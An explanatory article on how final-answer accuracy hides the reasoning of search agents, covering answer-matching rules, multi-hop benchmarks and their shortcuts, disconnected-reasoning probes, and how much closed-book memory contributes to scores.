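# What final-answer accuracy hides about how search agents reason

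## What does a search agent do, and what does its accuracy score measure?

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer. Given a question, it writes some reasoning, sends a query to a search engine, reads the results, and repeats this until it gives an answer. The "deep research" features of commercial chatbots work this way, as do many smaller models that academic groups train for research. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run (reasoning text, queries, retrieved text and final answer). A *step* is one unit of that record, such as a piece of reasoning or a query with its results.

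Researchers usually compare search agents by asking them questions with known answers and counting how many final answers match. This gives an *outcome score*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Process-level evaluation* separately scores the steps taken before the answer. The two scores can differ because an agent can reach a correct answer in several ways, sometimes without finding anything out.

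### From retrieval to search agents

A language model without outside sources can state only what it learned in training, its *parametric knowledge*, which may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as a language model coupled to a collection of documents that people can update. A search component, the retriever, looks for passages relevant to the question, and the model uses the question and the passages to write its answer. In the simplest version, the system searches once, using the question itself as the query.

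Some questions take more than one search to answer. An invented example is "In which city was the composer of the opera *The Salt Road* born?" An encyclopedia entry on the opera names the composer, Ilse Marten, and a biography of Marten gives the birthplace. The biography may not mention the opera, so you may need to learn the composer's name before you can find it. This is called a *multi-hop question*. It is designed to require two or more facts, either because one fact tells you what to look up next or because the answer combines several.

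Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from pipelines by who controls the sequence of steps. A pipeline follows a sequence that its designer fixed in advance, including any loops. For example, it might always search twice. In an agent, the model chooses during the run whether to retrieve, what to retrieve and how often.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write the agent's loop down formally. Before step t the agent has a history

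hₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where q is the question, each τ is a stretch of reasoning, each a is an action and each o is the observation that the action produced. From this history the model generates its next reasoning and its next action. If the action is a search, the results join the history and the loop continues. If it is an answer, the run ends. A run can also end with no answer at all, because the agent reached a limit on steps, a tool failed, or the history outgrew the amount of text the model can take in at once.

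Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a search agent built on small open models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the canonical example of an agent trained to search. A Search-R1 trajectory consists of four kinds of block, each between its own pair of tags: thinking, search, information and answer. The model is instructed to reason inside thinking tags whenever it receives new information, to put a query inside search tags if it lacks some knowledge, and to write a short answer inside answer tags once it needs nothing more.

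When the model outputs a closing search tag, a program outside the model pauses it, extracts the query, and passes it to the retriever. The program then pastes the results between information tags, and the model continues. If the model has produced neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions. In the main experiments, the retriever searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages per query.

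Jin and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning: the model attempts many questions, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a high reward more likely. The reward for a trajectory y on a question x is

r(x, y) = EM(a_pred, a_gold),

where a_pred is the text between the answer tags, a_gold is the reference answer, and EM is 1 if the two strings match and 0 if they do not. The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Nothing in it depends on what the queries were, how many there were, or whether the answer followed from the passages. The group chose this simplicity on purpose, to avoid the complexity of rewarding individual steps; its effect on search habits is a separate question with its own literature.

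The approach worked by its own measure, exact match. Across seven test sets, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 0.431, against 0.304 for single-search RAG and 0.181 for answering without retrieval, both using a model of the same family and size. The group excluded retrieved passages from the learning update because most of a long trajectory can be text that the model did not write. When they included the passages, the average fell to 0.343.

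### When does an answer count as correct?

Exact match is one of four common rules, and the choice among them can change a score without any change in the agent.

- *Exact match* (EM) gives 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string, usually after a clean-up that ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise.
- *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R).
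- *Cover exact match* gives 1 if the reference string appears anywhere inside the answer.
- An *LLM judge* is a second language model that receives the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

Suppose the reference answer to the opera question is "Vienna" and the agent writes "She was born in Vienna, Austria". Exact match gives 0. The answer has six words, one of them shared, so P = 1/6, R = 1 and F1 = 2/7, or about 0.29. Cover exact match gives 1, and a competent judge would mark the answer correct. Other phrasings split the rules differently:

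| Agent's answer | Exact match | F1 | Cover exact match | Competent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 1 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| She was born in Vienna, Austria | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | correct |
| Not Vienna but Graz | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | incorrect |
| Wien | 0 | 0 | 0 | correct |

The wrong answer in the third row has a higher F1 score than the right answer above it because it is shorter. "Wien", the German name for Vienna, scores zero under any rule that compares strings.

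Differences of this kind remain after averaging over a whole test set. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, reports that an untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 4.4% by exact match and 6.8% by F1 on the same questions, and that the best trained version scores 7.7% and 10.6%. Both measures rank the trained version higher, but the scores differ enough that one reported without its matching rule is hard to compare with others.

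An LLM judge can recognize a correct answer that is paraphrased, but it adds another model's errors to the score. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, while Liu and Zhu use GPT-4o on the same test set. Liu and Zhu use the judge only to decide whether the final answer is correct and compute everything else from human labels, which keeps the judge's mistakes out of their other measurements. Whichever scoring rule an evaluator picks, the score depends only on the final answer, not on the rest of the trajectory.

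### The test sets

Six test sets recur in research on search agents. Four of them use Wikipedia as their source, and Tang and colleagues summarise how their makers built them:

- HotpotQA (2018) contains multi-hop questions over Wikipedia passages, with human labels for the facts that support each answer.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) contains multi-hop questions that its makers constructed by a structured procedure.
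- MuSiQue (2022) joins single-hop questions into longer ones, so that the answer to one part feeds the next.
- Bamboogle (2022) consists of two-hop questions written by people.
- BrowseComp (2025) has 1,266 questions about obscure, entangled facts on the open web. Its makers designed them to be hard for people and models alike, but with short answers that are easy to check.
- BrowseComp-Plus (2025) takes 830 of the BrowseComp questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

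BrowseComp-Plus is the most useful benchmark for examining a trajectory, because people have labelled its documents. The original BrowseComp had questions and answers but no record of which web pages supported them. Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to find supporting pages. It returned nothing usable for 124 questions, and for another 137 the group could not download every page. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005 questions and completed 830 of them. They marked the passages that justified each clue and searched for more where o3's pages were not enough.

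An *evidence document* is one that the annotators judged relevant to a question, and a *gold document* is an evidence document that contains enough information to derive the correct answer. On average, a question has 6.10 evidence documents, of which 2.90 are gold, and about 76 distractors found by web searches on parts of the question. For the opera question, Marten's biography would be gold and the entry on the opera would be evidence only. The annotators could not find gold documents by string search alone. If the answer is "7", for example, the gold document may be a scholar's home page that lists seven publications without stating the number.

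The 830 questions are probably easier, on average, than BrowseComp as a whole, because a question was kept only if o3 or a student could assemble the evidence in reasonable time.

Because the collection was fixed, Chen and colleagues could vary one part of a system at a time, and their results show that accuracy depends on more than the model. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a retriever that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural retriever that matches meaning. The same change raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 14.6% to 35.4%. The length of the search results also matters. Agents saw only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, no gold document gives the answer in that portion.

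An agent's accuracy also depends on how many rounds it is allowed. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting hit the cap of 100 rounds on 354 of the 830 questions, and each of those counted as 0. Its accuracy could therefore not exceed 57%, even if it answered every other question correctly. The accuracy score does not distinguish those unfinished runs from wrong answers.

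The leading models now score close to 100% on the original BrowseComp. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Each figure is the model's highest score at any effort setting. Anthropic reported 88.0% in June for Claude Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for a team of agents, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the laboratories' documents.

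Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces the successors to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 82.1% on a different agentic search test, WANDR, and gives no BrowseComp figure.

If OpenAI ran all 1,266 questions, a score near 91% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The gaps between 90.4%, 90.8% and 91.5% are too small to rank those three models. We can therefore learn little from final answers on this test about which of the best agents searches better.

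In a November 2026 survey, Tang and colleagues find that researchers still judge search agents mainly end to end, on test sets inherited from systems that were not agents. Some studies also measure token cost or delay. Methods that examine individual steps or hold the supporting documents fixed exist, but they appear mostly in papers about evaluation and seldom in routine reporting. Tang and colleagues also point out that a wrong final answer does not show whether the agent failed to retrieve the evidence or retrieved it and ignored it. Liu and Zhu had likewise concluded in August that researchers report progress through final-answer accuracy and treat the trajectory as a by-product.

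### Four trajectories with the same score

Correct answers are as ambiguous as wrong ones. If four agents receive the opera question and each gives the single word "Vienna" as its final answer, every agent scores 1 under all four matching rules.

**Sound retrieval.** The agent searches for the composer of *The Salt Road* and finds the encyclopedia entry that names Ilse Marten. It then searches for Marten's birthplace, finds a biography with the words "born in Vienna", and answers "Vienna".

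In **recall from memory**, the agent answers without sending a query. It writes in its reasoning that Marten composed the opera and came from Vienna, both facts it learned in training.

**A lucky guess.** The agent finds Marten's name as before. Its second search returns a concert programme that mentions Marten's studies at the Vienna conservatory but gives no birthplace. The agent answers "Vienna" anyway. The same inference would fail for any composer who moved to Vienna to study.

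**Needless searches.** The agent sends the same two queries as in sound retrieval and finds both facts. It then sends fourteen more queries before answering. Some reword the birthplace query, and others are about the premiere and the librettist.

| Trajectory | Searches | Composer in retrieved text? | Birthplace in retrieved text? | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound retrieval | 2 | yes | yes | 1 |
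| Recall from memory | 0 | no | no | 1 |
| Lucky guess | 2 | yes | no | 1 |
| Needless searches | 16 | yes | yes | 1 |

A user can check an answer from sound retrieval by following its sources, but recall provides no sources. Recall would also fail on an opera that premiered after the model's training ended. The guess is the least dependable of the four, although its two sensible queries and a source that mentions Vienna make it look respectable at a glance. Needless searches produce an answer as well founded as sound retrieval does, but they use eight times as many queries.

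### Splitting accuracy into supported and unsupported answers

Call an answer *supported* if the text retrieved during the trajectory is enough to derive it, every hop included. Each correct answer is then either supported or unsupported, so

accuracy = P(correct and supported) + P(correct and unsupported).

An outcome score gives the sum and leaves the two terms unknown. Here are two invented agents, each tested on 100 questions:

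| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 54 | 24 |
| Correct and unsupported, from memory | 4 | 30 |
| Correct and unsupported, by guessing | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The retrieved text supports nine in ten of A's correct answers and four in ten of B's. Suppose both agents then get 100 new questions about events after their training, no harder to search for than the old ones. If memory contributes nothing and everything else stays the same, A would score 56% and B 30%.

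That forecast may underestimate B. An agent that skips a search because it can answer without one might still search well when it needs to, so B could make up much of the loss on the new questions. B's 36 unsupported answers don't show that it searches badly. The test recorded no successful search on those questions, so B's 60% is based on much less information about searching than A's.

The split doesn't separate efficient retrieval from needless searching, since both can end in a "correct and supported" answer, so efficiency must be measured separately. It also doesn't show whether the retrieved text produced the answer. An agent that already believes Marten came from Vienna can search for "Ilse Marten born Vienna", retrieve the biography and give a fully supported answer that it would have given anyway. Tang and colleagues credit retrieval with a correct answer only if the model could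 not have answered correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. Checking this takes further runs, for example with the search tools removed, which gives the agent's *closed-book accuracy*, or with every evidence and gold document deleted from the collection, as in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026).

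## Can a multi-hop question be answered without making the hops?

A multi-hop question can often be answered without making the hops. One question in HotpotQA asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The reader is meant to find that the animal is the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal, and it gives the former name, so a reader who has never heard of the reserve can still answer.

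HotpotQA has two versions. In the *distractor setting*, each question comes with the two *supporting paragraphs* its writer worked from and eight distractors that share words with the question. In the *open setting*, the system has to search Wikipedia. Most questions are *bridge questions*, where an entity such as the bonobo links the two supporting paragraphs. The rest ask for comparisons, such as which of two people was born first.

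Much of the research on shortcuts dates from 2019 to 2021 and uses the distractor setting. The models were small and mostly answered by copying a stretch of the supplied text. Their scores are outdated, but the research exposed weaknesses in questions that are still used to test search agents.

### Answering from one paragraph or one sentence

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine paragraphs, because it used BERT, a 2018 language model, to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model produced a candidate answer and a score for "no answer here", and it returned the candidate with the lowest such score. It reached 67.1 F1 out of 100 on the validation questions. The best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.8 on a separate hidden test.

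People could do the same. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and a different set of people scored 82.1 when one supporting paragraph was missing. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27% |
| Weak distractors: only one paragraph offers the right kind of answer | 35% |
| Redundant evidence: part of the question is enough to fix the answer | 26% |
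| Single-hop from the start | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% |

The kind of answer a question asks for is a strong clue by itself. When the group kept only five words of each question, starting at the question word, the model still scored 52.1 F1. Comparison questions were harder to answer without the hops, and the model did little better than chance on those that the group's rules classed as multi-hop.

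In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) restricted their model further, to one sentence at a time. It picked the sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. One of those questions asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence that names Delhi shares the words "hotel company" and "head office" with the question, so matching words is enough to find it. The 57.2% somewhat overstates how often one sentence is enough to answer the question, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers.

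The same model found the right sentence for 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, a multiple-choice test set. The answer options provided further clues. A model given only the question and the options chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while the best published system in the comparison reached 64.8% with the documents.

### Adding documents that break the shortcut

Even when a question allows a shortcut, a given model may not take it. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested this by adding decoys. They first read 50 bridge questions and found a word-matching shortcut in 26. One asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. Only one of the supplied documents mentions a vote like this, so a model can find the answer without working out who the father is.

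Each decoy is a copy of the document that contains the answer, with the answer changed, for example from "World's Best Goalkeeper" to "World's Best Defender". Randomly drawn titles replace the document's own title and any mention of the other supporting document's title. The decoy satisfies the last part of the question but is about somebody else, so the original answer remains the only correct one. In a check of 50 examples, no decoy contradicted the original answer.

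With the decoys in place, the exact-match score of a strong model of the time fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. On the questions it newly got wrong, 96.3% of its answers included text from a decoy. The score of a model designed to reason in two steps also fell, from 47.7% to 34.7%.

Training on decoys raised the first model's score to 37.7%, but it may not have learned to make the hops. When Min and colleagues chose harder distractors for their one-paragraph model, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on such distractors brought its F1 back up to 60.1, though the model still read only one paragraph at a time, so it must have found other cues.

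Misleading documents can also impair much larger models. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that several language models, including GPT-4, performed worse when given false reasoning paths that were wrong only in minor details.

### Asking the sub-questions separately

A system that answers a two-hop question by making both hops should also be able to answer each hop separately. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer…*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) used a trained model to split HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions each, and people checked and corrected the results to produce 1,000 verified examples.

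One original question asks what year Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. A model correctly answered "1999", but when asked which film that was, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

These failures were common in all three systems. The table shows the share of correctly answered questions in which the system failed at least one sub-question. "Lenient match" also accepts answers that largely overlap with the reference, such as "City of Angels" for "City of Angels (film)".

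| System | Failed a sub-question, exact match | Failed a sub-question, lenient match | Failed only the first, lenient match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60.4% | 48.9% | 23.1% |
| DecompRC | 50.4% | 38.4% | 22.3% |
| CogQA | 49.8% | 38.9% | 24.7% |

The last column is the best evidence of a skipped hop, because it shows cases where the system gets the final fact right but can't identify the entity that leads to it. The other failures are harder to interpret because the second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question, so a system that fails it may be failing only because the question was reworded. If we count only the cases in the last column, the systems skipped a hop in roughly a quarter of their correct answers, rather than half.

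*Omanic* (2026), a newer test set, makes this kind of check possible on longer chains because it annotates the sub-questions and intermediate answers of 967 four-hop questions.

### Disconnected reasoning

Sub-question tests require someone to write the sub-questions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, devised a test that needs only labels for the supporting paragraphs. They call reasoning *disconnected* when a model could produce the right output from the supporting facts without using one to select or interpret another.

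Let C be the set of supplied paragraphs, F the supporting paragraphs among them, and A the correct answer to question Q. Split F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂, that do not overlap. Run model M twice, each time without one part, and record its answer a and its confidence s:

(a₁, s₁) = M(Q, C without F₂)

(a₂, s₂) = M(Q, C without F₁)

The model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning if, for at least one such split, the more confident of its two answers is A. Neither run had all the facts, and choosing the more confident answer does not combine facts from the two runs.

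Two supporting facts can be split in only one way. In the opera question, f₁ is the entry that names Ilse Marten as the composer, and f₂ is Marten's biography. The confidence values below are invented. In the first case, no distractor mentions a birthplace. In the second, the distractors include biographies of three other composers.

| Supplied text | No other birthplaces | Three other composers |
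|---|---|---|
| All paragraphs | Vienna | Vienna |
| Without f₁ (the opera entry) | Vienna, 0.8 | Linz, 0.4 |
| Without f₂ (the biography) | Graz, 0.3 | Graz, 0.3 |
| More confident of the two partial answers | Vienna | Linz |
| Condition met? | yes | no |

In the first case, the model doesn't need to know who composed the opera, because Vienna is the only birthplace mentioned. In the second case it does need to know, and its correct answer when given all the paragraphs counts as combining facts.

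To score a model on a whole test set, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of its ordinary score and its score from the partial runs on each question, then average these minimums. They subtract this average from the model's overall ordinary score and credit the remainder to combining facts. A question with k supporting facts can be split in 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways, so a four-fact question has seven splits, and success on any one of them counts as disconnected reasoning.

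XLNet, a 2019 language model, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. By the probe's measure, 17.5 of those points came from combining facts and the other 54.4, about three-quarters, came from disconnected reasoning. A much simpler network scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points from combining facts. By this measure, nearly all of XLNet's advantage came from better use of such shortcuts. As a check, the researchers ran a version of XLNet that saw only one paragraph at a time and so could not combine facts. Its probe score almost equalled its ordinary score, as expected.

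The probe estimates how much a model *could* score without connecting the facts, but a model given all the paragraphs may connect them anyway. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that the probe can misclassify inferences when a model has already memorized one of the facts. If a model has memorized that Marten composed *The Salt Road*, removing the opera entry doesn't change its answer, and the probe classes a connected inference as disconnected. This is a serious limitation for testing today's language models, which have memorized far more than XLNet had.

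The group's remedy was to make the model classify whether the paragraphs it receives are enough to answer the question. Each question appears three times, once with both supporting paragraphs and twice with one missing, a different one each time. The model gets credit only if it correctly labels all three versions as sufficient or insufficient. An XLNet model trained to exploit disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on this test.

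### How MuSiQue was built to block shortcuts

The same four researchers then built a test set, *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), with this problem in mind. They start from a calculation. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, it completes k hops with probability of at most pᵏ. If it can correctly guess the answer to the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r, guessing is more accurate whenever r is greater than pᵏ. For p = 0.9 and four hops, pᵏ is about 0.66, so a model that can guess the last hop 70% of the time does better by skipping the earlier hops.

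To keep r low, they built long questions out of single-hop ones:

1. They collected single-hop questions from five existing Wikipedia-based datasets and paired them wherever the answer to one was a named entity in the other. "Who composed *The Salt Road*?" would pair with "Where was Ilse Marten born?"
2. They hid the linking name in the second question, leaving "Where was ___ born?", and gave it to trained models with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still answer, they dropped the pair. Only 26.5% of second questions passed. They also dropped first questions that models could answer without any documents.
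3. They chained the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops, and crowd workers rewrote each chain as one natural question.
4. They divided the questions so that no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph appeared in both the training set and the test set.
5. They gave each question 20 paragraphs, with distractors drawn from paragraphs that support other single-hop questions, so that the supporting ones would not stand out.

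The result was about 25,000 questions, on which shortcut models scored far lower than on the older sets (all figures are answer F1):

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees the documents but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

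The filtering and the careful division of questions both mattered. Without the filter in step 2, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2. With an ordinary random division into training and test questions, it scored 85.1, and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5.

The 2WikiMultiHopQA column shows that disconnected reasoning can score 63.4 points on a test set that had seemed harder to answer without making the hops. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced the set, reports that a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 lower on it than on HotpotQA, and treats this as evidence that many of its questions need several hops.

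MuSiQue only partly prevents shortcuts. When Trivedi and colleagues reran their filter with models trained on the finished data, it would have rejected another 21% of the second questions. MuSiQue is also harder for every model, which lowers shortcut scores along with the rest. The type of model used for the table's bottom row scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue when it worked normally. On both datasets, disconnected reasoning could reach about 80% of the normal score.

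Recent models can answer questions in all three sets without the intended evidence. *REALHOP* (2026) tests whether models stop answering correctly when the evidence for a required hop is deleted. On its measure of dependence on that evidence, averaged over a panel of models, the three sets score only 16.6% to 27.4%. Questions built from another set, FRAMES, using the paper's own method score 88.9% to 89.9%. A deletion test alone can't show whether a model remembered the missing fact or never needed it, so the contribution of memory has to be measured separately.

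### Counting hops in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, so researchers can compare the hops a model reports with the hops a question was meant to need. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* for six models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from R1. They sampled 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, gave the models the documents, and analysed 1,080 responses after removing faulty items.

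They define a hop as a reasoning step that draws on a new document, and compare the model's count with the reference count. Their seven categories look like this for the opera question, which has two reference hops:

| Hops | Category | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | Fully correct | Opera entry, then Marten's biography |
| Same number | Partially correct | Opera entry, then the biography of a different Marten |
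| Fewer | Fully correct | Marten's biography only |
| Fewer | Partially correct | Another composer's biography only |
| More | Trailing irrelevance | Both correct documents, then the librettist's biography |
| More | Early irrelevance | An article on the theatre, then both correct documents |
| Any | Question misinterpretation | Looks for the city of the premiere |

An earlier draft of the scheme had a separate "shortcut" category for correct answers reached using only valid hops, but fewer of them than the reference. The final scheme groups these with wrong answers that resulted from stopping too soon, so identifying shortcuts requires checking both the label and whether the answer was correct. Yadav and colleagues say such skipping happens occasionally, and mention Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing it on comparison questions.

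Extra hops were much more common. They were the most persistent error across models and datasets, and grew worse on longer questions. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, early irrelevance appeared in 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses and 73% of those from the smallest Qwen-based model. Fully correct reasoning also became rarer as questions got longer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model's reasoning was fully correct on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop and 9% of four-hop. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, by contrast, most models' reasoning was fully correct about 80% of the time.

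Yadav and colleagues also state that correct answers came almost exclusively from fully correct reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. DeepSeek-R1 had very high accuracy on MuSiQue but a much lower rate of fully correct hops, and accuracy on HotpotQA stayed high even though extra hops were most concentrated there. Models can evidently stray somewhat in their reasoning and still answer correctly.

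The labels describe what a model wrote, which may differ from how it reached the answer. In *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023) examined a model trained to list its supporting passages before answering, and found that it sometimes listed the wrong passages and still answered correctly.

### What changes when an agent finds its own documents

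A search agent has to find its own evidence instead of choosing from ten supplied paragraphs, so the shortcut through weak distractors mostly disappears. If a question asks for an animal and only one of the ten paragraphs describes one, a model can pick it without making the hops, but Wikipedia describes thousands of animals. In the open setting, the one-paragraph model of Min and colleagues fell from 67.1 to 38.4 F1. Some of that fall came from poor retrieval. The model scored 39.1 with 500 retrieved paragraphs and 53.1 when the two supporting paragraphs were added, so many questions could still be answered with a single hop despite the many distractors.

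Two of the weaknesses that Min and colleagues found by hand, redundant evidence and questions that were single-hop from the start, are in the questions themselves, so they apply fully to search agents. Together they account for 34% of the sample. Word matching also applies, but in a different form. An agent given the Schmeichel question can search for "IFFHS 1992 vote" and may reach the father's page without first working out who the father is.

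The wording can also help an agent that does make every hop. From the opera question, the agent can see that it must find a composer and then a birthplace, so it only has to follow that plan. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) calls this *path-hinting* and proposes questions without it, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The agent has to discover the intended route, which goes through a brother, the brother's stepmother and her husband. On the open web, a single page might name the father, so whether a question is multi-hop depends on the available documents as well as on its wording.

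These tests can be adapted for search agents. An evaluator can give an agent each sub-question as a separate task. The disconnected-reasoning probe requires a fixed document collection, such as BrowseComp-Plus's, so that the evaluator can delete every document that states a given fact. Checking which hops an agent made in an ordinary run requires labels for each hop, which some newer agent test sets provide.

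An agent can make fewer hops than the reference without being at fault, because the reference records one route and there may be a shorter one. If a music encyclopedia's article on Marten gives both the birthplace and the list of operas, an agent that reads only that article has all the evidence it needs, even though counting documents would put it one hop short. An agent can also skip a detail that isn't needed to identify the answer. A HotpotQA question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures adds that this industrialist became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so an agent can safely leave the shipbuilding detail unchecked.

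The bonobo shortcut works only when the documents describe no other animal with a former name. If they included a paragraph about a gorilla that also had one, the reader would have to guess. Adding true documents would not affect the Kaiser Ventures question in this way, because they would not change who founded the company.

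## How much of the score comes from what the model already knew?

A model can also skip the hops by recalling the answer from memory, even if the question's writers blocked every other shortcut. Measuring closed-book accuracy is the simplest way to find out how often this could happen.

*LiveBrowseComp* ran this closed-book test in May 2026 and followed it with two others. One let agents search but removed every document that supported the answer. The other traced whether the idea behind each query came from the model or from a retrieved page. The paper concludes that search agents often use the web to confirm what they already believe, a habit it calls *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. The closed-book scores show that models know many of the answers, but the other two tests are weaker evidence than they first appear.

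### Answering with no search tools

The closed-book test covered six models and four test sets: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA (which tests general tool use), and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, with 2,500 expert-written academic questions). Each model attempted each question four times, and the main measure was *pass@4*, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once. Across the 24 combinations of model and test set, pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

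The highest score on BrowseComp was 44.5%, from MiniMax M2.5, but that figure is an outlier. On BrowseComp-Plus, the subset with labelled documents, five other models scored between 19.7% and 25.5%. *Section 6*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored a similar 24.0% on BrowseComp with no tools and no extended reasoning, compared with 86.9% with search.

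Two models with nearly the same score can differ greatly in how much they know before searching. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 44.5% without search to 73.0% with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4% to 69.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered with its reasoning mode off, which may explain some of the closed-book gap.

On the older Wikipedia test sets, search may add almost nothing for a large model. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, wanted a model that would write answers from retrieved evidence without adding its own knowledge, so they tested two candidates without retrieval. Their 3,869 questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA, a set of single-fact questions. The table compares exact-match scores with those of a single agent that could search:

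| Model | No retrieval | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 36.65 | 37.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.58 | 31.38 |

Search added 12.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.6 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek comparison is approximate, because Cai and colleagues name the version that searched (V4-Flash) but not the one that answered without retrieval. Search may also have corrected some answers and spoiled others, which would leave the totals similar. But the group had already removed 256 questions that an agent answered without sending a query, so the full test sets probably depend on memory even more.

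A model can answer a closed-book question correctly without having memorized the answer. Many HLE questions call for expert reasoning, and a model may work out the answer from general knowledge. According to R&D World, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on HLE without tools and 64.5% with them. The small gain suggests that HLE is a poor test of searching, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the answers.

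### What four attempts do to a guess

Pass@4 makes guessing look more successful than it is. Suppose a model has narrowed the opera question down to four equally likely cities and picks one at random each time. It has a 25% chance of being right on each attempt, but a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68).

In general, if a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, then

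pass@4 for that question = 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

The pass@4 score for a test set is the average of this quantity over all questions, while the mean accuracy per attempt is the average of p. The same pass@4 score can therefore correspond to a range of mean accuracies. For MiniMax M2.5's pass@4 score of 44.5%, the limits are as follows.

- **Highest mean accuracy.** The model always answers 44.5% of the questions correctly and never answers the others correctly. Extra attempts change nothing, so mean accuracy is also 44.5%.
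- **Lowest mean accuracy.** The model has the same chance p on every question. Then 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.445, so (1 − p)⁴ = 0.555, 1 − p = 0.863 and p = 0.137. Mean accuracy is 13.7%.

An even spread gives the lowest mean because each further attempt at the same question adds less than the one before. Concentrating the correct answers on fewer questions wastes attempts on questions the model has already answered, so it takes a higher mean accuracy to reach the same pass@4. (Four recorded attempts could in principle average as little as 44.5 / 4 = 11.1%, but only if the model got every solved question right exactly once, which is very unlikely over hundreds of questions.)

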